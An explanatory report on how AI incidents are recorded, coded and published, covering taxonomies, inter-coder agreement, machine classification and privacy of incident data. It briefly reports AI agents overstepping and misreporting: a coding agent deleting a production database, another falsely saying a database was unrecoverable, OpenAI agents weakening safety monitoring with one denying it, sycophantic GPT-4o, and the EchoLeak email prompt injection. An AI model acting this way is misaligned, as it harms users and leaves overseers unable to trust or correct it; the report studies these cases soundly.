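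In one company's system, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, software that turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The system still used the old model for users' questions, so the questions no longer matched the index properly. It kept retrieving documents, but irrelevant ones, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them. This went on for nine days until a user complained.

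A journalist who interviewed that user would have heard only about bad answers. The engineers described the change that caused them and explained that nobody noticed because every component still seemed to work. Of the 150 incidents, 51% involved this kind of silent decline. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect it, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

Two researchers read each report and recorded where the failure began, how it spread, how the team detected it and what the root cause was. They then merged their codes into 23 failure modes, grouped into five categories by the part of the system where the problem started. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84 for agreement after two rounds of reconciling differences, so two new coders reading the same reports for the first time would probably agree less often.

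Paul and Nandy ran 23 experiments, one for each mode, in which they deliberately caused faults. These measured how well certain remedies worked on failures already in the list. Paul and Nandy do not report a test of whether the list is complete. A better test of completeness would be to code a fresh set of reports and see whether any needed a new mode.

The selection of reports also limits the results. Paul and Nandy required a documented root cause, so they excluded failures that engineers never explained. That makes sense for a catalogue of remedies, but an unexplained failure may be the best clue to a new category. The company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source ones are skewed towards two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

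### Uneven detail, hindsight and reading time

Reports vary greatly in how much they explain, even within the same system. Feldman and colleagues read 165 ASRS reports filed by drone operators between 2021 and 2024. The median length was 170 words. In 106 of the reports (64%), the writer described what they had been thinking, which a form with only factual fields would not have captured.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to stop the story at a decision and ask readers what they would have done. Only 40 reports (24%) had enough detail for this. These averaged 395 words, compared with 155 for the others. Only 27 reports met all the criteria for the exercise, and just three of those were shorter than the median.

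This was a demanding and unusual use of the reports, and Feldman and colleagues note that short ones may be valuable for other purposes. The three authors divided the reports among themselves, so only one person coded each report unless it raised a question for the group to discuss. However, the reports came from the public database, for which NASA's analysts had already picked the more useful submissions, so those left out may well be less detailed.

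A narrative's length is at best a rough guide to its usefulness. A long account can describe the reporter's emotions in detail and omit the software version, while the alert about the two charts needed only a place and a discrepancy. Operators of a reporting system can ask the reporter for more detail, which is the purpose of the ASRS phone call. Editors of a database based on news stories usually have no equivalent, because the journalist they could contact is unlikely to have the system's logs.

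Hindsight is harder to correct. People know how an event ended when they report it, and this can affect which moments they remember and how sensible their choices seem. The drone operator might have told a less orderly story if the drone had hit the helicopter. Reynard makes the related criticism that accident investigators reason backwards from incomplete facts to a plausible chain of causes.

NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* sometimes prints the first half of a report with the question "What would you have done?" and gives the ending later. This may reduce hindsight for readers, who have to judge the decision with roughly the information the reporter had. But the reporter knew the ending when writing the account, so the format cannot remove hindsight from the text itself.

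Narratives take skilled analysts a lot of time to read. In 2023 the ASRS received 106,087 reports, or 408 per working day, and two analysts had to read each one. If each reading took five minutes, screening would take 68 hours of staff time a day, before any coding or phone calls. By 2026 the ASRS was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. Software can do some of this reading, but its accuracy then needs checking.

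### The facts that only logs contain

Most public accounts of AI incidents come from people who could see what a system did but not how it worked. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* what an investigator would need to find the cause. They divide possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information that the agent used. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled its inputs, such as overlooking or misreading an instruction. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

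They apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness that let a specially written email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The table shows how far public information can explain the weakness.

| Possible cause | What is public | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | It did not block the email or the leak | Documentation of the filters and a record of changes to them |
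| Information the agent received | The email contained hidden instructions | The email and the prompts passed to the model |
| The model's handling of the email | It followed the instructions | The model's outputs and any written reasoning |

Ezell and colleagues cannot tell from the public facts whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The first would suggest work on separating trusted from untrusted text, and the second would suggest work on refusals. A longer news story would not answer the question unless Microsoft had given the journalist its records.

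Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent could use, and any settings investigators need to reproduce the event. They also recommend that developers keep fuller records in case an investigator asks for them, including every input and output, changes between versions, tool errors, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

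Software records logs while an event is happening, so they are less exposed to hindsight and faulty memory than narratives or fields that a person fills in. But logs also have gaps. A log of what appeared in a browser may not show that the user agreed to share data in an earlier session, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

An agent's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. In 2026 a Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's later statement, "I violated every principle I was given", but this does not explain how the deletion was possible. According to the same account, the agent could delete the data because it used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion.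 In another incident, Replit's agent wrongly told its user that nobody could restore his database.

Logs are also temporary. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Thirty days would be enough for most failures noticed within a week, but not for a delay as long as the one before Anthropic noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had records because the model was under test, but a customer's logs might have expired.

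A single field can connect a narrative to its logs. Users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the matching records. The user can then concentrate on what went wrong and why it mattered, without having to guess which technical details are relevant.

### Accounts from AI companies

Developers' own accounts could be the most informative, since developers have the logs. In one early example, OpenAI reported on an April 2025 update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. It disclosed the date, the model and the suspected cause, which was a set of changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that combined they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". An outsider could hardly have worked this out from conversations with the model, but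 OpenAI still presented it as a hypothesis, which suggests that full access does not guarantee a firm answer.

OpenAI has since published accounts of its agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June, so the public learned of many months later. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two further cases on 20 October in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

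These descriptions include details that are hard to record in a form, such as the link between an ordinary instruction and an unexpected action, and the company's doubts about its own explanation. But whether "benign" is the right word depends on exactly what the instructions permitted and what the agent did between receiving them and issuing the denial. To check OpenAI's interpretation, an outside investigator would need the wording of the instructions and the full sequence of actions, rather than a summary.

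Developers also choose which incidents to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of its incidents the 19 cases represent, or whether the company favors the ones it understands best. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Anthropic's account of its models' unintended actions had a different limitation, since it left out names and some details.

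### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare free-text and structured forms for AI incidents. The ASRS cannot settle the question because its reporters fill in both, and NASA's descriptions of the system include no controlled comparison. The studies of drug and medical device reports compared fields with narratives in existing records rather than assigning reporters to different forms. Feldman and colleagues found that detailed reports were longer, which does not show that asking people to write more would produce better reports.

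In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show volunteers the same recordings of agent failures and randomly give each person a form with fixed fields, a blank text box, or both. They could then compare each report with a list of the facts needed to explain the failure, and measure how long people took and how many gave up. At least one failure should be of a kind the form's designers did not know about, because testing only familiar failures would give the form an unfair advantage.

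## Coding narratives afterwards and revising the categories

Coding free-form reports afterwards works only if the reports contain the facts needed to assign categories and coders agree well enough for the totals to be meaningful.

### The taxonomies applied to the AI Incident Database

The AIID has worked this way since 2021, when it added its first taxonomy. The announcement, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, explained that people can reasonably classify the same incident differently. The database therefore hosts several taxonomies, and the outside groups that contribute them are responsible for the results.

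CSET's harm framework focuses mainly on what happened to people. It counts something as AI harm only if an entity experienced harm, or possible harm, that coders can link directly to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists 82 coded incidents from the information and communication sector, but only 59 of them meet this definition. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work.

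CSET's coders also answer questions about the setting, including whether the incident happened during a developer's test and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. The answers would have recorded part of what was unusual about the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted. But that test was meant to be controlled and reached a live website, so the coders would have had to choose between the two conditions.

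The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how a coder works from what is certain to what is speculative. If a news story is about a bad translation, the coder can tell from the text that the system's goal was translation. The coder then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology the system probably used and what probably went wrong. If early coders guessed wrongly about translation systems, later coders who consult their records may repeat the mistake.

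The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines the label "known" as almost certainly true and "potential" as probably true, so "potential" is a stronger claim than it sounds. Coders attach the passage that supports each label and can explain their reasoning in a comment. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Including these labels can change a count considerably. The page lists convolutional neural networks, a common design for analysing images, as a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in another 39.

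MIT's two taxonomies come from a catalogue of AI risks. The causal taxonomy has fields for entity, intent and timing. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven broad areas, such as misinformation or malicious use, and then into subdomains. A language model assigned the labels. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, a human as the main cause of 281, and "other" for eight.

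| Taxonomy | Main question | Coders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | What harm occurred, and to whom? | Two people per incident | 214 incidents in 2024 |
| GMF | What was the system for, and why did it fail? | People with technical expertise | 188 incidents in 2024 |
| MIT causal and domain | What kind of risk was it, and who or what caused it? | A language model | 988 incidents on the AIID's page, 1,600 in MIT's own tracker |

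The AIID held more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues counted the CSET and GMF labels, so each taxonomy covered about a quarter of them or somewhat more. CSET reports that it coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, or about 12 a month, and then stopped. In mid-2026, the AIID was adding new incident numbers at about four times that rate. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed data sources for AI security in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* and found that nearly all AIID records had the core fields, such as title and date, but most lacked labels from the optional taxonomies.

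Sidhu and colleagues write that no taxonomy covers the whole AIID. One did in 2021, when CSET applied the first edition of its taxonomy to every incident then in the database. MIT's tracker now falls just short, with 1,600 incidents, while the highest AIID incident number was 1,697 in September 2026.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by luck, which is common when there are only two possible answers:

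κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each coder used each answer.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether a person had a real opportunity to stop the system.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
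| Coder A: no | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 incidents, so p_o is 0.70. Each coder answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "yes" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases and both say "no" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. Adding these gives p_e = 0.505, and so:

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

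The coders achieved about 39% of the agreement possible beyond chance. On a widely used scale, that is "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40), below "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the AIID, 958 are labelled "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned the timing labels at random in these proportions would agree 94% of the time. If real coders agreed on 95% of the incidents, kappa would be only about 0.16.

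### How well people agree

Published agreement figures for AI incidents vary widely. The largest recent study to report them is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), in which Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AIID. Two people independently coded a random 150 of these, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use.

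Severity is even harder to rate consistently. In MIT's pilot study, two experts read the reports on ten incidents and rated how serious each of ten types of harm was. Their weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement, was only 0.31.

Engineers agree much more closely when they use a few narrow technical categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), they sorted failures in a running AI service into four root causes, such as infrastructure or configuration, and reached a kappa of 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for six categories of measurement failure, but this is based on one annotator agreeing with the author on 20 incidents. If their true agreement rate were 86%, they would still have about a 5% chance of matching on all 20.

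| Source | Judgement | Incidents compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |
| MIT | Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 | 0.73 (alpha) |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, four options | 31 | 0.89 (kappa) |
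| *Evaluation Blindness* | Type of failure, six options | 20 | 1.00 (kappa) |

These studies differ in both source material and categories, so the table is only a rough guide to which judgements are difficult.

Coders can also agree because a rule tells them what to choose, even if outsiders would dispute the rule. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They code the harm by its reported outcome, as loss of life, and record the emotional dependence under the failure mode. The rule is reasonable, but anyone who counts only psychological harms will miss the case.

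Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples for CSET's taxonomy reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

### The classifier behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker

Language models can code far more incidents than a small team of people. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of the tool behind MIT's tracker. That version made two separate requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident.

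In the first request, the model received the raw reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms by type, and assigned the causal, domain and subdomain categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. For example, an angry opinion piece might make a small financial loss seem catastrophic.

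Because the steps are separate, the second request cannot recover anything the first left out. If the summary step misses an injury mentioned near the end of an article, the severity step cannot rate it. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, which helps a reviewer find where an error began. It also records a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

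Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings one or two points away from a human's. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Errors were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for quantified harms.

MIT ran a more formal test in June 2026. The two experts discussed their ten incidents and agreed on a label for each rating, and the team compared eight models' labels with this consensus. With the original instructions, several models did at least as well as the human baseline on severity, domain and cause. The risk levels in the EU AI Act were much harder to assign, and four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on them less often than chance would predict.

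The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all of these clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The team wrote the clarifications after seeing errors on the same ten incidents it used for the final score. MIT plans to keep a separate set of human-coded incidents to check later versions. The baseline was also low because it measured how well the two experts agreed with each other, while the models were compared with the experts' consensus. Each expert would probably have agreed more closely with that consensus, since both had helped write it.

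For the causal taxonomy, MIT measured the percentage of exact matches without correcting for chance. Every model scored well, but a program that always answered "post-deployment" would also score well on timing if the sample resembled the rest of the database.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but its *How is AI harming us?* page says a systematic validation is not yet complete. Both statements can be true, since ten incidents are enough for a pilot but not for a systematic validation.

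### Other tests of machine coding

Larger tests have also produced good overall scores. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code what people and organisations did to repair harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model's accuracy was 87% for the type of action and 79% for who was responsible. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident, and its kappa rose to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt. They refined and retested the prompt on the same 100 incidents, so the score may be lower on new ones.

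A high overall agreement score can hide weaker agreement on one part of the decision. Mengesha and colleagues had a model decide whether AIID incidents matched a precise question about injuries involving self-driving vehicles. On the final yes-or-no decision, the average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69, higher than the 0.56 between pairs of humans. But on whether the right kind of harm had occurred, the model's kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for the humans. Only three people rated these incidents, and the researchers regard the exercise as a basic check.

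The clearest evidence that errors vary by category comes from security. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models classify 6,639 incidents, most of them from software vulnerability databases. For each incident, each model chose one of 20 security risks or "out of scope". A person also labelled 1,200 incidents, recording a first judgement before seeing the models' votes.

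The models' precision, the share of incidents given a label that belong under it, ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up related text. The models often confused these weaknesses with data poisoning. They also had difficulty separating attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, since attackers often do both.

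An analyst who knows the error rates can correct a count. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and the basic correction is:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If a model puts 200 incidents in a category with 13% precision, only about 26 belong there. If its recall is 50%, it has found half of the true cases, so the estimated total is about 52. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate method that also carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking. Low precision by itself lowers the estimate, and only missed cases raise it, although Lambros and Wilson write that low precision leads to "large upward corrections".

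The correction works only where someone has measured the classifier's errors. Lambros and Wilson did all 323 of their dedicated precision checks on security records and none on the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which read more like news stories. When they ran the classifier on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had labelled, it reproduced only 26% of the labels. Anyone who adds a category to an AI incident database therefore needs a new sample of human-coded cases for it, even if the model performed well on the old categories.

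### Splitting codes and recoding old records

Revision often starts with the incidents that fit the existing categories badly. Very few incidents fall under "other" in MIT's taxonomies, but 253 of the 988 fall under "lack of capability or robustness". That subdomain covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, which could describe almost any malfunction. Someone looking for a new kind of failure would probably learn more from those 253 accounts than from the eight whose cause is coded as "other".

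For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand, starting with an existing list of engineering failures. Reading the incidents led them to divide the broad code "implementation failures" into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning and failure to follow the norms of a situation. They also added codes for the ways people use AI, because so many of the incidents did not begin with an engineering fault.

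Splitting a code can make a trend appear where there is none. Suppose a database has 60 implementation failures in 2025. Its editors split the code at the start of 2026 and file 66 incidents under the new codes that year, 36 of them as hallucinations. A chart of the codes would show hallucinations rising from zero to 36 and implementation failures vanishing. Adding the new codes together allows a correct comparison of 60 incidents with 66. To find out whether hallucinations increased, someone has to reread the 60 old records.

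Categories are easier to revise when they are arranged in a hierarchy. Jiao and colleagues mostly kept the broad harm categories from earlier research and added specific types beneath them, such as sexual exploitation and compulsive use, where the general types lost important details. Analysts can still compare totals for the broad categories with older work that used the same ones.

Recoding takes more effort when a new category draws on several old ones. If coders have filed reports of agents mistaking live systems for practice ones under four codes, editors who split only one code will miss the reports under the other three. The editors have to search the whole database, and machine coding helps most with this kind of search.

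MIT has expanded its harm scale from ten types to 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. Each incident gets a separate severity rating for each type, so adding types does not remove incidents from the original ten. Someone still has to rate the old incidents for the three new types before those types can be charted over time.

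Labels also need a version number. The AIID keeps CSET's two editions separate, which matters because the first included a field for overall severity, while CSET left severity to future versions of the second. However, the AIID's *CSETv0* page, which covers the first edition, displays a description of the second. The AIID's copy of MIT's domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains, but MIT now uses 24. Because GMF has no fixed list of tags, a missing tag on an old record may mean only that the tag did not exist when the record was labeled.

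MIT plans to reclassify the full database with a new model and revised instructions. This will make the years comparable, but the new figures may not match those MIT has already published. Keeping both sets of labels would let analysts measure the difference. If the old classifier labels 20% of 500 incidents as fraud and the new one labels 26% of the same 500, the increase of six percentage points comes from the change in classifier, not from a rise in fraud.

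### New categories from 9,705 articles

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026) shows both the strengths and the limits of this approach. The researchers studied how people and organisations respond to AI incidents. They started with MIT's taxonomy of mitigations, which has four categories and 23 subcategories drawn from published frameworks, and tested it on 9,705 news articles from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC.

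GPT-5-mini first extracted the actions mentioned in each article, under instructions not to infer anything the text did not state. It then proposed draft categories for batches of about 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared these drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever did not match. They added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and "avoidance and denial". They also added nine subcategories, seven in the new categories and two in existing ones.

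These gaps are substantial. A taxonomy based on recommended practice is unlikely to include denying responsibility, but news reports show that companies do it. However, denial is a response to an incident rather than a way to mitigate harm, so a total that includes it no longer measures what the original taxonomy was meant to measure.

Popchanovska and colleagues describe their result as a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage. The figure comes from dividing the 9,629 labels in new subcategories by the 14,365 in old ones. The new subcategories account for 40% of all the labels, and the number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. The figure is also based on articles rather than incidents, so it partly reflects press attention.

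The researchers reviewed 300 classified texts and revised the prompt until they were satisfied with the results. The share of labels in each category changed by only 1–3% between prompts. This shows the results were stable, but a model can make the same mistake under every prompt. The researchers defined accuracy as agreement among themselves and did not report a kappa.

In one example, the mitigations that the model extracted from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids included both the removal of more than 50 channels and YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content. Removing channels is an action, but the statement is a company describing itself favourably.

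### Facts that later coding cannot recover

Machine coding greatly reduces the work of changing a database's categories. CSET's work on nearly 300 incidents took two years, while a model might recode thousands of narratives overnight. This partly supports the case for dropping fixed fields at intake, so that people can write whatever they like and analysts can extract the structure whenever they have a new question.

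A model cannot extract information that a report leaves out. About 2,800 of the 9,705 articles that Popchanovska and colleagues studied mentioned no mitigation, which could mean that nobody did anything or that the journalist did not ask. Jiao and colleagues tried to include only reports with enough detail to code, yet 112 of their 1,331 incidents still lacked the information needed to identify the harm to the child.

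The gaps can also create false trends. Suppose a person had a chance to stop the AI in half of all incidents in both 2022 and 2026. Journalists mention this in 20% of those cases in 2022 and 60% in 2026, because several well-known failures have led them to ask about it routinely. A perfect classifier would find such a chance in 10% of the 2022 incidents and 30% of the 2026 ones. Human oversight would appear to have tripled, although only the reporting had changed.

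Coders sometimes fill gaps with assumptions. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed this was the wrong decision. Jiao and colleagues instead recorded possible worst cases with a separate flag, so analysts can leave them out. Agreement on that flag was only moderate (kappa = 0.58).

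A model must also be able to leave a question open. Mengesha and colleagues told theirs to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. By default, they gave it only an incident's title, short description and named parties, with an option to add up to 4,000 characters from one report. The model would not have received a detail found only in the fifth news story, even though the AIID had kept it. Supplying all the reports would solve that problem, but it would not help if none of them contained a model version or an approval log. A question on the intake form is still the easiest way to collect such facts.

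## Privacy, confidentiality and legal exposure

An intake form can ask for a hospital's name, an exact date or a software version, but the database's operator must then decide how much of this to publish. Deleting some fields or making them less precise protects people only if outsiders cannot identify them from what remains, and a measure called k-anonymity helps to test this.

### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

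A *quasi-identifier* is a field that does not identify anyone by itself but can when combined with others. An incident's country, month and sector are typical examples, since someone may know them from a news story or from working where the incident happened.

A table has *k-anonymity* if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. If k is 4, someone who knows all the quasi-identifiers for an incident will find at least four matching records and cannot tell which one describes that incident.

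Suppose a database holds 1,500 incidents from one year. The operator removes all names and considers two ways of publishing the rest.

| | Detailed version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | 20 sectors | 5 sectors |
| Place | 40 countries | 5 regions |
| Date | 12 months | 4 quarters |
| System | 15 types | Left out |
| Harm | 10 types | 4 types |
| Possible combinations | 1,440,000 | 400 |
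| Average records per combination | 0.001 | 3.75 |

The detailed version has 960 times as many possible combinations as it has records. If incidents fell into them at random, all but one or two of the 1,500 records would be unique. Real incidents cluster in certain countries and sectors, which reduces the number of unique records. But even if all the incidents were spread evenly across just 1% of the combinations, about 90% of the records would still be unique.

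A unique record identifies someone only when a reader links it to outside information. For example, a local newspaper might report that a Norwegian hospital withdrew an AI transcription tool in March after a patient received the wrong dose. A reader who searched the database for healthcare, Norway, March, transcription and physical injury would find one record. Its other columns might reveal that the hospital had ignored an earlier warning, which the newspaper's reporters did not know about.

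In the coarse version, the same reader could search only for public services, Europe, the first quarter and harm to people. This would probably return several records, perhaps including one about a Spanish benefits algorithm that wrongly stopped someone's payments in January. But the Norwegian regulator could no longer count its own country's incidents, and nobody could tell a run of dosing errors in March from errors spread across the quarter. Nor could anyone compare transcription tools with chatbots, because the records would not include the type of system.

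An average of 3.75 records per combination does not guarantee any minimum. If the 1,500 records fell into the 400 combinations at random, about 35 would still be unique, and about 416 (28%) would be in groups smaller than four. Clustering makes this worse. If 1,000 records fell into 20 common combinations and the other 500 were scattered among the remaining 380, about 134 would be unique. To guarantee a minimum of four, the operator would have to find the small groups and merge or withhold them, which could hide the first sign of a new kind of failure.

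Guaranteeing a minimum number of matching records does not fully protect privacy. If the victim attempted suicide in all four matching records, an outsider learns this about the person without knowing which record is theirs. The operator also has to guess which fields outsiders could know. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data that an organisation has aggregated or stripped of names. In one of the studies they cite, researchers identified people from smartwatch health data.

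### Identifying details in narratives

Operators cannot test a narrative for re-identification risk the way they can test structured fields, because a narrative has no fixed list of quasi-identifiers. "I was the only pharmacist on the night shift" names nobody, but the writer's colleagues would know who wrote it. If a narrative quotes a social media post directly, a reader may be able to find the post's author by searching for the quotation online.

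To reduce the risk, NASA's aviation system removes names and makes dates, times and other revealing details vaguer, while keeping much of the story. Redaction blacks out particular words and leaves the rest as the reporter wrote it, although readers can sometimes guess the missing words from context. An editor can also replace the account with a summary, but may leave out a detail that a later researcher needs.

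Some operators withhold the free text. The US Food and Drug Administration's standard quarterly files on drug side effects contain coded fields such as age, sex, drug and reaction, but no narratives. Outsiders have to request individual case reports under the Freedom of Information Act. By contrast, the public files of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System include the free-text description of what happened, without names and contact details.

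This difference affects what outsiders can check. The agency's staff could compare the narratives of duplicate drug reports, but an outside researcher could not do so from the quarterly files. The researcher could at least try with vaccine reports. The vaccine files carry more risk, because they also give the person's age, sex and state and the date of vaccination. Someone who knows when a neighbour was vaccinated and fell ill might find the record and read the rest. Readers can also quote an unverified account of a death as if it proved that the vaccine was responsible.

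Tiered access is a compromise between publishing and withholding reports. Frase and Dixon recommend it partly because reports may contain personal details or describe exploitable weaknesses. A middle tier between the public and the regulator could let approved researchers read edited narratives under a confidentiality agreement. But people in lower tiers cannot check the conclusions of those in higher ones.

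Anonymised summaries also do little to hide who reported an incident when there are few possible reporters. California exempts AI developers' incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries instead. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so a detail such as the month of a model's release could be enough to identify an unnamed frontier developer.

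### Automated-driving crash reports

A paragraph in an incident report may be blacked out to protect the privacy of the people involved, such as a patient or a driver, or to withhold company information that could help competitors.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA treats automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under certain conditions, separately from driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

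According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency protects people's privacy in the public data by removing personal details, giving dates only as a month and year, and withholding the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. The agency keeps these fields confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request.

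Tesla is the main company that asks to withhold crash narratives. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds 99.9% of its driver-assistance narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, so the public cannot read the narratives for most of these crashes. The 85% share is not a crash rate, and NHTSA points out that companies with better data connections to their cars learn of more crashes.

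Tesla's practice now differs between its two kinds of report.

| Type of report | Tesla | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Withholds nearly all narratives | The large manufacturers above publish nearly all |
| Automated driving | Withheld all narratives until spring 2026, but has since published them | Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility publish theirs |

Tesla was still publishing its robotaxi narratives in autumn 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

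### What 17 narratives added

Tesla first withheld its robotaxi crash narratives and later released them, so readers can see what the narratives added to the structured fields. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists all 17 crashes, which took place in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026.

In two of the crashes, a person was driving the car by remote control. In July 2025 the car would not move forward under automated control, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade. Tesla had reported both as crashes with the automated driving system engaged, so an analyst who saw only the structured fields would probably have blamed the software.

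A similar crash in Houston that May was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Analysts can find that crash by its code, but they have to read the narratives to find the earlier two.

Withholding the narratives had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. Six of the 17 cars were stationary when something hit them. Four were waiting at red lights, one was at a stop sign and one was waiting to turn left. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault.

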